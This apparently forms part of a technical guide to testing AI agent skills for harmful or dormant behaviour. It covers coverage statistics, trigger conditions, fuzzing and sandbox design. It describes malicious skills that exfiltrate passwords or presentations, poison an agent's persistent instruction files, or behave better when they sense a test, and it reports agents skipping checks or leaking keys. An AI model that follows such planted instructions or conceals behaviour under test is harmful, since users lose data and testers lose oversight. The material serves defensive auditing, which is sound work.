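### McNemar's test

When a tester has many tasks and runs each one once with the skill and once without it, McNemar's test can compare the two conditions. It uses only the discordant tasks, those in which the behaviour appeared in one run but not the other. If the skill makes no difference, the behaviour in a discordant task is equally likely to have appeared in the run with the skill or the run without it.

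Suppose that in nine tasks the agent opens unrelated files only with the skill, and in one task only without it. If the skill has no effect, each of these ten discordant tasks is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰, so p = 0.02. If the skill has no effect and the agent opens unrelated files in 10% of runs, 50 tasks will produce an average of 4.5 discordant tasks in each direction. The test will then rarely find an effect, but someone reading the pairs one by one would almost certainly blame the skill for at least one of them. With only five discordant tasks, even a five-to-none split gives p = 0.06, so a small set of tasks may be unable to show an effect.

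Tank and Nama used the test to compare sets of skills with no skills. With one set, Claude Code correctly answered ten Treasury questions that it had got wrong without skills, and got two wrong that it had answered correctly without them, which gives p = 0.039. But this was one of 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level, about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if the skills have no effect. After they corrected for this, only three comparisons remained significant, all with the same host agent and the same set of spreadsheet tasks.

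McNemar's test can show only whether a behaviour is more common overall in one condition. If a skill causes the behaviour in some tasks and prevents it in equally many others, the test will find no difference. It also can't show which tasks the skill harms. Zhang gives the example of an agent that solves every task half the time, with or without the skill. With one independent run per condition, the skill will appear to break 25% of the tasks. With three runs per condition, 34% of the tasks will still have fewer successes with the skill, although it has no effect on any of them. Adding tasks makes this figure more stable but doesn't remove the error.

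The test also can't account for repeated runs. Ten pairs of runs on one task don't count as ten tasks, because they show only what happens in that task. The paired sign-flip test in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) is more flexible because it works with scores. For each of ten tasks, it takes the difference between the scores with and without the skill, then compares the average difference with the averages from all 1,024 ways of reversing the signs. A tester who runs each task several times per condition can use the rate in each condition as the score, so the repeats make each task's result more precise.

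### Runs in which the agent ignores the skill

Sometimes the agent never opens an installed skill. Leaving such runs out of the count makes sense when testing whether a behaviour can occur, but when comparing runs with and without the skill, it can make the skill appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

Zhang shows this with a skill that has no effect. Every run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent happens to open the skill only in runs that succeed. If the tester keeps only the pairs in which the agent opened the skill, the success rate is 100% with the skill and 50% without it. Pairing the runs by task doesn't remove this bias, because the selection depends on what happened within each run.

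To learn what happens when a user installs the skill, the tester should keep every run, as *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) does. To learn what the instructions do once the model has read them, the tester can load the skill by command in every with-skill run, as in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. Loading it by command doesn't show how often the agent would have chosen the skill by itself.

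### Testing whether a skill helps

Skill authors use the same design to measure quality. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, which runs each task once with the skill and once without it. A task scores 0 if the agent fails with the skill or doesn't use it, and 100 if the agent succeeds only with the skill. If both runs succeed, the score depends on tokens and time. It is 50 if the skill leaves both unchanged, 75 if it halves them, and 35 if it doubles them. The skill's score is the average over all tasks.

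This scoring hides some harm, because a task that the skill breaks gets the same 0 as one that the agent can't solve with or without the skill. It can also give a skill points for luck. If a skill has no effect on success, tokens or time, a quarter of the pairs will still get the full 100 points on tasks that the agent solves half the time. The skill will average 37.5 points on these tasks and 50 on tasks that the agent always solves, so its score partly reflects the agent's ability.

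SkillTester's security score comes from separate tests, which check for unsafe actions, access beyond the skill's role, and leaks of sensitive data. Wang and colleagues don't pair these tests with no-skill runs, so if the agent writes a password to a log, the score can't show whether the agent would have done so without the skill.

Anthropic's skill-creator is a skill for writing and testing other skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, it gives each test run to a separate agent with a clean context. Other agents can then compare the outputs with and without the tested skill, or from two versions of it, without knowing which is which. This keeps them from favouring the new version because it is new. Blind comparison doesn't protect against chance differences between two runs, and the page gives no figures on how often the comparing agents are right.

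Skill-creator can also show that a skill is no longer needed. If a new model passes the tests without the skill, the skill's techniques may have become part of the model's normal behaviour. A small difference between conditions can therefore come from a capable agent rather than a bad skill.

SkillEvaluator, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, reports the difference between scores with and without a skill as "Skill Lift". In August 2026, NVIDIA published results for more than 300 of its own skills, tested in Claude Code and Codex. On a scale from 0 to 100, average correctness rose from 46 without the skills to 87 with them, while security rose from 97 to 98. The scores for efficiency and for finding the right skill also rose, but opening the skill counts toward both scores, and the agent can't do that in runs without the skill.

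For 85% of the skills, each task had only one attempt per condition, and NVIDIA warns that the scores of individual skills vary. An average over thousands of runs can be reliable even if many of the individual scores are not, so a user deciding whether to install one skill needs more runs of that skill.

Kevin and colleagues describe the method behind SkillEvaluator and test it on 947 pairs of results from 58 skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the skills raised the overall score by an average of 0.21, or 0.18 when counting only answer accuracy and whether the agent reached its goal. The overall score fell in 87 pairs. Some of these drops came from unstable runs, but in other cases the agent read the skill and then skipped a check or gave an incomplete answer.

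A quality test can miss a leak even when it includes a no-skill run. Kevin and colleagues put a fake key into a transcript and had an agent process it with a skill for cleaning up transcripts. The agent got full marks for accuracy both with and without the skill. But with the skill, it removed the key only from the final file, and a check of the intermediate files found the key in one of them. This was a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often the leak happens.

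### Comparing versions of a skill

A skill that passed its tests may fail after an edit. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests a skill whenever a developer proposes a change to it. The developer stores a test request and the expected result with the skill. The system installs the changed version in a clean session, runs the request, and can compare the outcome with that of the last version known to work.

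The agent can hide a fault in the new version. In one test, a skill for analysing images gave the agent the wrong names for commands. The first command failed, so the agent corrected the name and finished the task. An ordinary check of the final result would have given the skill full marks. AEVAL has a separate agent grade the run against criteria written beforehand, and a criterion counts as failed if the agent could meet it only by repairing the skill. Here, AEVAL recorded three errors and two repairs.

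This rule is useful for safety tests too. If the agent notices that a new version of the invoice skill would delete the user's files and corrects the command, the files survive, but the fault is still in the skill. A tester should record the correction and the outcome separately.

Anand and colleagues offer mostly individual cases as evidence and postponed a full quantitative study. Their pass rates are also hard to compare because the grader writes a new list of criteria for each run. In repeated runs of one skill on one task, the lists contained between 10 and 18 items. A new version of a skill could therefore score lower because its list was stricter. To compare two versions, a tester should write one list and use it for both.

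Using stored results for the old version can also mislead, because the provider may have changed something since those runs. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* acknowledges this problem in its comparison, where most of the runs without skills were older than the runs with them. Rerunning both versions in alternating order over the same period spreads any such change across the two conditions.

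## Measuring which instructions and code were reached

Comparing conditions can show only the effects of the parts of a skill that the runs used. Pass or fail results don't identify those parts, because an agent can complete a task after using one paragraph of the skill, or without opening it.

### What a passed task leaves out

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, used SkillsBench, a benchmark that pairs tasks with relevant skills and checks the results automatically. They kept the tasks and relevant skills the same while installing more and more irrelevant skills. Three open-weight models opened no skill in 9.3% of runs when there were no irrelevant skills, and in 51.6% of runs when there were 1,000. But the share of tasks they solved at least once in three runs fell only from 51.6% to 38.6%, because they could sometimes solve tasks without opening the skills.

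Agents can also leave relevant skills unopened. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), agents opened the skill provided for a task in only about 48% of sampled cases. When the task told them to use the skill, the figure rose to 94%, but they still skipped some of its steps and contradicted others. By contrast, in three of the datasets in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, agents read a general workflow skill in all five repetitions of every task. Because rates vary this much, testers have to check the tool calls in their own traces to see whether a skill was opened.

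The more skills a task depends on, the less likely an agent is to open all of them. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with an independent 60% chance of opening each of four skills will open all four in 13% of runs.

An agent may follow a skill closely enough to produce the right files but ignore its instructions about how to produce them. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived separate requirements for the result and the process from the skills behind 842 tasks. Agents met the process requirements much less often than the result requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 met all the process requirements in fewer than 3% of tasks.

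### Coverage of scripts

Coverage is the share of a skill's listed instructions or code that the runs exercised. Standard tools can measure it for scripts. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the script's decision points that occurred.

Suppose the script in the invented invoice skill splits any file above 10 megabytes and then extracts the data. A run with one large file executes every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the run never skips the splitting step, so branch coverage is only 50%. The tester needs a small file to test the other branch.

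The tester should list every script in the package before the first run, because some coverage tools leave out files that never ran. The setup script that Pandey and colleagues found, which no other file in the skill refers to, would then appear with 0% coverage.

Code coverage can't reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version omits the second rule. One ordinary test executes every line of this version, so the test that would expose the fault looks redundant. In a comparison of automatically written tests, those guided by coverage of the written requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks, while those guided by code coverage found 18% and 24%.

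Counting executed lines of code can't show which instructions in SKILL.md were reached, because the instructions aren't code. The host agent's program runs much the same code whether the model follows a rule, overlooks it or never opens the file.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay measures coverage of agents in other ways, such as the share of available tools used, the share of possible action sequences seen, and the share of intended models tested. Model coverage is useful if people will run a skill on several models. But a single run of the invoice skill on readable invoices could use every tool, giving 100% tool coverage without testing the rule for unreadable invoices.

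### How Skill Coverage labels a run

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) introduces a measure for written instructions. A language model first reads the whole skill and rewrites each instruction in the form "When X, the agent shall Y". For example, a rule about always using Excel formulas becomes an instruction that, when adding a calculated value to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use a formula to calculate it. People then check the list against the skill, merge duplicates, split compound instructions and correct the conditions. They also remove author names, version numbers and background, because no trace could show an agent following them. This produced 4,283 instructions from 202 skills.

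Next, a second model, the judge, receives one instruction and the whole trace and checks whether X arose. If the agent never added a calculated value to a spreadsheet, the instruction is "not covered". If X did arise, the judge checks whether the agent did Y. Writing formulas is a pass, and calculating the values in Python is a fail. Both count as coverage because the run tested the instruction. Opening the skill doesn't count as coverage, and neither does a closing message in which the agent claims to have followed it.

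In a security test, a "pass" means only that the agent obeyed the skill, even if the result is harmful. If the skill tells the agent to attach a password file to an invoice summary as "account records", the agent passes that instruction by complying and fails it by refusing. The tester therefore has to record harm separately.

Two people labelled 359 pairs of instructions and traces to check the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They agreed on whether the run had reached the instruction in 98.05% of cases, and the judge agreed with the human labels in 88.58%. Its agreement fell to 81.89% when it also had to distinguish passes from fails. Its 41 errors about reach would shift measured coverage by about 11 percentage points if they all went in the same direction, and by less if some cancelled out. All the traces came from GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the judge's accuracy may differ on other agents.

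### Coverage on SkillsBench

Tan and colleagues applied the measure to five combinations of host program and model, each of which ran 87 SkillsBench tasks three times.

| Model and host program | Instructions reached | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 45.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 43.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.6% | 53% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 41.6% | 38% |
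| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 38.7% | 53% |

Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%, and the agents that passed more tasks didn't reach more instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the fewest tasks but had the second-highest coverage.

Within each combination, successful runs reached more than failed ones. Tan and colleagues report 50% to 61% for successful runs and 42% to 48% for failed ones. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because these ranges don't fit the table. Claude Code's overall average of 38.66% can't be lower than the averages for both its successful and its failed runs. Even in successful runs, agents failed to follow about 27% of the instructions they reached.

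Coverage can be low even when the tasks are well chosen. A general PDF skill may explain how to extract text, fill in forms and merge files, and few tasks need all three. When GPT-5.5 wrote a separate skill for each task in *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the runs missed fewer than 1% of the lines that contained instructions. For a general skill, the tester should therefore look at what a whole set of tasks reaches. The figures in the table are averages over single runs, so they don't show how much the three runs reached together.

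### What happened when failed instructions got more emphasis

The labels can also help explain why a task failed. For each failed task, Tan, Huang and Sun looked for instructions that the agent had reached but not followed, and a model judged whether these could have contributed to the failure. They then made those instructions more prominent in the skill, for example by turning them into a checklist, without adding new advice. In three new attempts at each task, an average of 16.0% of the failed tasks passed. The rate ranged from 7.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% for GPT-5.5.

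Some of those tasks would have passed anyway, because agents vary between runs, and the study has no reruns with the unchanged skills. The later study by Tan, Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 7 of 52 previously failed SkillsBench tasks, or 13%, when it ran them again with the same skills. The two studies used different skills, so the comparison is loose, but chance could explain much of the 16.0% and is less likely to explain the 30.7% for GPT-5.5.

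The later study also has a better test of whether the labels help. An agent revised the skills for the 52 failed tasks in up to five rounds, with or without coverage labels. It recovered 24 tasks with the labels and 19 without. When the researchers ran the final skills three more times, an average of 22 tasks passed with the skills revised using labels, and 17 with the others. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is 0.3 to 9.7 tasks, so the labels probably help, but the benefit could be very small.

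### Five runs of the invoice skill

Suppose the invoice skill contains ten instructions, and a tester runs it on five different inboxes. In the table, ✓ means the instruction's condition arose and the agent followed the instruction, ✗ means the condition arose and the agent didn't, and – means the condition never arose.

| Instruction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
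| 1. When starting, take the PDFs from the inbox | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2. When reading an invoice, use the bundled script | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. When the data is ready, sort the files by supplier | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4. When the files are sorted, write a summary | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5. When finished, tidy up | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. When a supplier is new, create a folder | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
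| 7. When an amount is in a foreign currency, record the currency | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| 8. When an invoice is unreadable, ask the user | – | – | ✗ | – | – |
| 9. When two invoices have the same number, flag them | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10. When account records are present, attach them | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Reached in this run** | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| **Reached so far** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

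The average run reached 62% of the instructions. The union, which is every instruction that at least one run reached, covers 80%. It includes instruction 8, although the agent has never followed that instruction.

The count in the last row stops rising after the third run. If the inboxes are a varied sample of the firm's real invoices, this is a sign that ordinary work rarely needs the two remaining instructions. But if the tester made all five inboxes from a template that gives every invoice its own number, no run can reach instruction 9, and the count would still be 8 after 500 runs.

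The counts are the same in both cases, so a formula that estimates unseen behaviour from them gives the same result. For each unreached instruction, the tester has to check whether any of the tasks could have met its condition. A quick check is to add two invoices with the same number to the next inbox. If the count rises to 9, the earlier tasks were too alike.

### Why one visit is not enough

An instruction counts the same in the union whether one run reached it or every run did. The tester should report how many runs reached each instruction, because only those runs could have shown how the agent behaves there. All five runs reached the line about tidying up, but they would probably still miss behaviour A (deleting the working folder).

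The rarer the condition that triggers an instruction, the more runs a tester needs. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour with a probability of 5%, the tester needs 59 runs that reach the instruction. If two inboxes in five contain a foreign currency, it takes about 148 runs to get 59 that reach instruction 7. Putting a foreign invoice in every inbox reduces the total to 59.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested twelve models on simulated aircraft emergencies, with three runs of each task. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the required steps left out in a failed run were carried out in another run of the same task. The models had no written procedure to follow, so agents with a skill may be more consistent.

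The judge's mistakes also affect the union. Suppose the judge wrongly marks an unreached instruction as reached in 10% of runs, independently each time. The chance that the instruction has entered the union by mistake is 41% after five runs and 88% after 20. Missing an instruction that was reached matters less, because a later run can correct the error. A person should check the trace for any instruction that the judge marked as reached only once or twice.

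### What the list leaves out

Coverage also depends on how the tester lists the instructions. If the tester splits instruction 2 into separate instructions for the supplier, date and amount, the same five runs reach 10 of 12 instructions, or 83%. Percentages from different lists therefore aren't comparable, and if coverage rises after an edit to the skill, the cause may be a change in the list rather than better tests.

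The wording of a condition matters even more. The tester could have written instruction 10 as "When writing the summary, attach account records." Every run writes a summary, so all of them would count as reaching the instruction. But behaviour B (the password leak) needs a password file, and none of the sandboxes contained one, so the leak would not occur in any run even though coverage would be 90%. For a suspicious instruction, the condition should name the file or event that could lead to harm.

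The list can only include behaviour documented in the package. The "debugging helper" skills that ESET described downloaded their harmful scripts during a run, so a tester could reach every instruction in the package without having listed those scripts. Anything a skill fetches needs its own entry once it appears in a trace. The list also leaves out cases the skill gives no advice on. If the skill has no rule for credit notes, the list won't show that the tester never tried one.

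### Dealing with unreached instructions

*Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba Cloud looks for gaps in test coverage before it runs a skill. Three agents independently list the operations the skill calls for, and reviewers settle the final list. For each test, an agent and a reviewer then decide which operations should follow from the request, the starting state and the user's expected answers. For example, if a skill creates a network only when none exists, a test that starts with a network can't cover that step.

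Alibaba Cloud measures how well a skill works only after checking that the skill's tests, taken together, should reach at least 80% of it. Of the first 157 skills, 57 fell below that threshold, although the median was 91.3%. The check shows only what a test should reach. An agent that ignores the skill may reach none of it, so the tester still needs the trace to see what the agent reached.

Using both checks helps a tester decide what to do. If no test should have reached an instruction, the tester needs a new test, such as the inbox with duplicate invoices. If a test should have reached it but the trace shows that it didn't, the tester should first find out why. The agent may not have opened the skill, or an earlier step may have failed. Sometimes the fault is in the skill, because the instruction's condition is too vague to test. Si and colleagues' process can then lead to a recommendation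 to rewrite the instruction, and it also lets testers record an exception.

When a test isn't practical, the report should name the instruction as untested and give the reason, for example that it needs an account with a payment service. A percentage alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show which instructions were missed. The invoice skill would just meet an 80% requirement with 8 of its 10 instructions reached, but one of the two unreached instructions is the line that causes the password leak. Because that line is suspicious, it must be tested, and the verdict stays "unresolved" until a run with a decoy password file reaches it.

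## Reaching logic that ordinary runs leave dormant

A tester who finds an unreached instruction has to work out which condition it depends on and create that condition in the sandbox. For the line about "account records" in the invented invoice skill, the condition is the presence of a password file. Other instructions may depend on a date, an earlier session or a second skill.

### Types of trigger condition

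| The condition depends on | Example | What the tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A step that applies only when the user edits an existing file | The job, its inputs and its wording |
| Files and accounts | A password file, or a login for a mail service | Decoys, dummy accounts and stand-in services |
| Stored history | A note that an earlier session left in the agent's memory | The saved memory and settings, or the order of several sessions |
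| The date | A rule for the last day of the month | The sandbox's clock |
| Other installed skills | Two skills that change the same file | The mix of installed skills |
| The model's judgement | An instruction to attach files "if useful" | The model, the host agent and the number of runs |
| Signs of being tested | Better behaviour in an artificial-looking environment | How closely the sandbox resembles a real user's computer |

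The kind of task a tester requests can matter as much as its content in triggering dormant logic. Zhao and colleagues describe a PowerPoint skill with a mandatory "backup" step that uploads the user's presentation to an outside server. The upload happens only when the user asks to modify a presentation, so a tester who asked only for new presentations would never see it.

Logic that depends on stored history needs a longer test, because the cause and the effect can fall in separate sessions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists a threat in which a skill writes hostile text into the agent's permanent instruction files and so changes later sessions in which nobody uses the skill. A tester who resets the sandbox after every session will never see this effect. The tester should instead treat a sequence of sessions as one run, using the skill, keeping the saved state, giving the agent an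 unrelated task in a new session, and only then resetting the sandbox.

Testers can't set the model's judgement directly, as they can a clock. An agent may read a harmful instruction without acting on it, as SkillDetonate's misses show. Testers can give such an instruction more chances to take effect by doing more runs, using a different model or restarting from just before the decision.

Some malware hides its harmful behavior when it detects a test environment, and Ji and colleagues expect skills to do the same. They recommend varied and more realistic sandboxes, stand-ins for outside services, and repeated runs with different prompts. They say these measures reduce the problem but do not solve it, because no test environment is guaranteed to expose everything a hostile author has hidden.

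### Supplying a condition instead of repeating runs

A tester can save many runs by supplying the condition that behaviour B (the password leak) depends on. In ordinary runs, the leak has a probability of 0.01 per run, so the tester needs 299 runs in freshly chosen environments for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a dummy password file in every sandbox, the probability is 0.5 and five runs are enough.

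The saving is larger when a behaviour needs several conditions. Suppose the leak also required the date to be the last day of the month, about one day in 30. Its probability in ordinary runs would fall to about 0.0003, and the tester would need about 9,000 runs. Adding the password file would reduce this to 179 runs, and also setting the clock to the last day of the month would bring it back to five.

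But the five runs show only that the leak can happen when a password file is present, not how often users will lose a password. To estimate how often, the tester has to multiply 0.5 by the share of real environments that contain such a file. A firm can find this share by checking its own computers, without running an agent.

The tester also has to know about a condition before supplying it, and learns about most conditions by reading the skill's files. Reading the raw text is safest because some instructions don't show on a formatted page. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, for example, searched for instructions inside HTML comments and invisible characters.

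### Runtime Skill Audit: from reading to testing

In Lan and Xiao's method, Runtime Skill Audit (RSA), a language model first reads the skill's files and the findings from a static scanner. It then writes a profile of the skill's apparent purpose, the tools the skill may lead the agent to use, the sensitive files or saved state it may touch, and any known attack patterns it resembles. RSA uses the profile to choose what to test, not to decide whether the skill is malicious.

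RSA then writes one or more tasks. Each has a request that an ordinary user might make, a list of files to create beforehand, and settings such as a time limit and network access. For the invoice skill, the request might be to file this month's invoices and prepare a summary for the accountant, and the files might include a password file. The agent carries out the task in a sandbox where only the target skill is enabled, so RSA can't find harm that depends on a second skill.

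If a run fails before it reaches the suspicious part, another model diagnoses the failure, makes a repair and tries again, up to a fixed limit. It chooses from a short list of repairs that includes rewriting the request, adding a missing file, extending the time limit and switching on the network. If the skill needs an application that the sandbox lacks, such as a Gmail client, RSA supplies a fake one that records how the skill tries to use it. These steps keep a broken run from being mistaken for a clean one. If the trace still doesn't support a judgement, the verdict is "uncertain".

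Lan and Xiao tested RSA on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills for OpenClaw. It caught 44 of the malicious skills (88%) and raised false alarms on four of the benign ones (8%). The most accurate static scanner caught 70%, with 12% false alarms. When that scanner also used a language model, it caught 98% but flagged 90% of the benign skills. With only 50 skills of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals for RSA are wide, at about 76% to 94% for detection and 3% to 19% for false alarms.

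Without its knowledge base of attack patterns and its notes from earlier audits, RSA caught 82% of the malicious skills and raised false alarms on 16% of the benign ones. The difference from the full system is three malicious and four benign skills, which could be due to chance. Lan and Xiao don't report results with generic tasks or an unprepared sandbox, so their figures can't show how much the targeting helps.

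In another experiment, an automated attacker rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds. Two static scanners caught all 20 at first and none after one or two rounds, while RSA still caught 19 or 20. But in each round the attacker kept the version that did best against the static scanners, so the experiment doesn't show how well RSA would do against an attacker trying to evade it.

RSA can also flag a skill without its harmful code running. One skill in the test claimed to tidy report notes, but one of its scripts checked the notes for words such as "archive" and, if it found any, prepared to send the agent's login file to a remote server. The agent read the script first, recognised the leak and refused to run it, so the verdict was "harmful blocked". A less careful agent might have run the script without reading it, and the trace would then have looked clean if the notes contained none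 of the trigger words.

### Calling scripts without the model

When the dormant logic is in a script, the tester can run the script directly. A direct call uses no tokens and normally gives the same result each time, so the tester can quickly try many arguments, dates and files. It also reaches scripts that the agent never starts, such as the setup script that Pandey and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues' test procedure can run a skill's installation scripts and other entry points this way.

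Truong-Le and colleagues have the agent in their sandbox create harmless dummy inputs and try setup checks, dry runs and a script's own tests. These are good first steps, but a dry run may skip the code that does the harm.

A direct call leaves out the model's decisions. It can show that a setup script changes the host agent's settings, but not that an agent would start that script. It also can't find behaviour B, because the invoice script only extracts data and the leak comes from a line in SKILL.md that the model has to interpret.

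### Varying the wording of requests

The way a user words a request can affect whether the agent opens a skill and how it interprets the instructions. Suppose one wording in ten makes the agent delete the working folder half the time, and the other nine never do. The average probability of deletion is 5%, the same as for behaviour A. If the tester picks one wording at random and runs it 20 times, the chance of seeing a deletion is 10%. If the tester picks 20 wordings at random and runs each once, the chance is 64%.

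For the invoice skill, the tester might give a short command in one run and detailed directions in another, or mention that an accountant needs the summary. The request should never ask for the harmful act itself. If the tester tells the agent to send the accountant every password it can find, a leak shows only that the agent obeyed the user.

Fuzzing automates such variation. A fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the target on them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Ordinary programs can often process thousands of inputs in the time an agent takes to finish one task. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes TrustProbe, a fuzzing tool that needs a full agent session for every attempt. It therefore looks for routes by which text in a skill could lead to a sensitive operation, then uses its sessions to test them. TrustProbe generates its own skills to find weaknesses in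 host agents, but someone varying the requests for an existing skill can save sessions in the same way.

### SkillFuzz: skills that cause harm together

A skill that is harmless alone can cause problems when an agent uses it with another. *SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) searched a library of 196 skills for such combinations. The library has 19,110 possible pairs and more than 1.2 million groups of three, so running all of them isn't practical.

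SkillFuzz searches plans instead of running the skills. A model receives a task and the full text of up to five skills, and writes a plan. SkillFuzz then measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much this plan differs in meaning from the one the same model writes without any skills. Hu and colleagues call this difference drift. If the drift is large enough, a second model looks for goals in the plan that neither the task nor any single skill calls for.

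To choose combinations, SkillFuzz first has a model summarise what each skill requires, what it changes and what it must leave unchanged. The search starts with single skills, random groups and the pairs whose summaries conflict most. When a combination produces an unrequested goal, SkillFuzz extends it with another skill related to that goal.

Across eight planning models and ten tasks, SkillFuzz found 1,188 unrequested goals. In one case, a skill for analysing contributions and another for processing CSV files led the model to plan changes to data it was only allowed to read. Hu and colleagues then ran the 98 highest-risk combinations on a Claude-based agent. A model that judged the traces found the predicted behaviour in 80.6% of them.

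They ran the riskiest combinations, so the rate is probably lower for the rest. They also don't report control runs with each skill alone. In one example, the task was to update a PDF, and the agent also planned an audio version of it. The two skills were for text-to-speech and audiobooks, so either one alone could have led to this.

Drift was severe, by Hu and colleagues' definition, in 66.5% of plans with five skills, about 14 times the rate with one skill. Some of this increase may come from giving the model more text, since drift measures how much a plan has changed, not whether the change is harmful. SkillFuzz also shows the model the full text of every skill, whereas an ordinary host agent shows only the descriptions until the model opens a skill. The figures may therefore overstate how often users encounter these combinations.

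In a comparison on one task, covering more pairs did not uncover more severe cases. Random selection covered 94.5% of the pairs and found 64 goals with severe drift, while SkillFuzz covered 39.7% and found 90. Someone vetting a single skill has an easier job because they can install it alongside the skills their users already have, starting with those that touch the same files or services.

### Covering ten conditions with six tests

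Conditions of different types can also combine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a hidden trigger as a function of the current conversation, the environment, the agent's memory and the state of the host program. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, so testing each one five times would take 5,120 runs.

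Combinatorial testing usually covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. For any two conditions, at least one test has both present, at least one has neither, and at least one has each without the other. Six tests are enough for ten conditions, as in this plan for the invoice skill:

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
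| Password file | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Invoice above 10 megabytes | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Foreign currency | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Unreadable invoice | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Duplicate invoice number | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| New supplier | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Notes from an earlier session | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Last day of the month | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| Second skill installed | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
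| Request mentions the accountant | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |

Each condition is present in three of the first five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other. Test 6 covers the case where both are absent.

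The plan leaves out 30 of the 120 possible combinations of three conditions, so a behaviour that needs one of those combinations can't appear.

The tester still has to repeat the tests because the model's choices vary. The password file is present in three of the six tests, so running each test once gives an 87.5% chance of seeing behaviour B. If a behaviour needs two conditions and then appears half the time, both conditions may be present in only one test. The tester would then have to run the whole set five times (30 runs) for a 97% chance of seeing it.

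One condition can also keep another from taking effect. If the agent stops to ask about an unreadable invoice and nobody answers, the run never reaches the summary, so the password file makes no difference. A tester should count a pair of conditions as tested only if the run got far enough for both to matter, as in the coverage measure of Tan and colleagues.

### Forcing branches in malware

In all the methods so far, the tester creates a condition and lets the skill respond. Malware researchers have also developed ways to make a program take a particular branch.

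Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, presented a system that uses multi-path exploration to look for malicious actions that occur only under certain conditions. When a program reaches a branch that depends on an input, such as the date or a file, the system saves the program's state and follows one path. It later returns to the saved state, changes the input to fit the other path, and follows that one too. The method also shows which conditions lead to each action. Moser and colleagues found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on what they read from their environment.

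Forced execution makes a program take a chosen path without searching for an input that leads there. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) overrides the outcomes of a small number of branches, so it needs neither the right inputs nor the right environment. A program forced down a path can easily crash, for example by using data it never loaded. X-Force detects and repairs such errors so the program can continue.

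Following every path soon becomes impractical even for an ordinary program. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) notes that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give more than a million paths.

### Paths that could never happen

Forcing a branch can produce behaviour that no real input would cause. Suppose a script deletes a folder only after the user confirms. If the tester forces the script past that check, it deletes the folder without permission. The trace shows what looks like a serious violation, although the script is safe in normal use.

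A tester should therefore treat harm on a forced path as a suspicion, and look for real files, dates and requests that lead to the same behaviour without forcing. If the search fails, the finding is unconfirmed but not ruled out, because the tester may have missed the right conditions.

*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a way to automate this check for code. A language model writes down what each function should guarantee. A symbolic execution tool then treats the function's inputs as unknowns and calculates values that would break the guarantee. An agent reviews the results, and a final test confirms each real bug by running the unmodified application.

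The same approach could work for a skill's scripts. It is much less suited to written instructions, because no solver can calculate which request will make a model interpret a vague sentence in a harmful way.

### An agent that would follow every written branch

Ji and colleagues propose a "force-execution agent", a model trained to carry out every branch in a skill's written instructions, including those an ordinary agent would skip. This would address the main reason for SkillDetonate's misses. They haven't built it, and nobody else seems to have published one.

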